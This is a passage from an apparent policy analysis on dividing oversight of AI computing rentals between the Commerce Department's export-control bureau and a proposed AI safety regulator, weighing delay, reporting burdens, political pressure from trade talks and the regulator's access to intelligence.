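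Delay would hurt the largest customers most. Sixty days is a long wait for a developer that needs only five months to train its model, and the exception for missing information could extend it. The agencies could reduce the delay by approving large customers once a year instead of reviewing every rental. Companies with smaller customers would face no new wait.

Only this design of the three deals with the customer who uses both sites. Whether that justifies a new veto depends on how many customers are large enough to meet the threshold. Two agencies could carefully review a few dozen, but if there are thousands, the threshold is too low.

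### Objections to dividing control

Companies would object first to duplicate reporting. They already have to investigate who owns their customers, and some will soon have to send BIS monthly reports. A safety regulator would also want to know about training runs and test results. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power they sell to Chinese-owned customers from the rest, so the existing rule may already affect how companies arrange their data centers.

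A single report would remove much of the duplication, but only if the agencies agreed on definitions. "Customer", for example, could mean the company that signs the contract, its ultimate parent or the person typing commands. BIS cares most about the parent, while a safety regulator would care most about whoever trains the model. Congress could require the report to name all of them. The objection to reporting is mainly its cost, but companies that own tens of thousands of chips would spend little on it compared with what they spend on hardware.

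A more serious worry is that the government would use safety findings in trade negotiations. When reporters asked about Megaspeed in November, President Trump acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce. According to ABC News, he suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. He left the same day for a trip on which he expected to meet Chinese leader Xi Jinping. If officials would hold back an export restriction to protect trade talks, they might also press a regulator to soften its findings about a Chinese developer, or to publish harsh ones when that would help in the talks.

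Supporters of a split can reply that BIS alone has not avoided this problem, and that an independent regulator would at least make it visible. The regulator could apply the same tests to American and foreign developers and publish the results. If the President then wanted to allow a rental to secure a trade deal, the override would let him do so openly without changing the regulator's finding. This is a good answer if the regulator is independent, but a weaker one if the President can fire its members, as he fired an NRC commissioner in 2025. There would also be more reason to pressure a regulator with a veto than one that only gave advice, so the third design carries the greater risk.

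Critics could also point out that a safety regulator would lack intelligence about foreign buyers. Investigators needed Nvidia's sales records, site visits and interviews to build their case about Megaspeed, and a regulator that tests models could not gather such evidence alone. It would depend on summaries from the departments it was supposed to check, as the NRC did. In the worst case, it would approve a rental that BIS knew to be suspicious, or refuse one over concerns that better information would have resolved.

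Security clearances and access to BIS's files would solve only part of this, because even Energy Department officials who review BIS applications often cannot see BIS's reports on buyers. Congress could instead let the regulator refuse a rental only because the developer's models were dangerous or because the developer would not allow tests, and leave questions of ownership and diversion to BIS. The regulator would then not have to make the kind of general security finding that the NRC had to make with incomplete intelligence.
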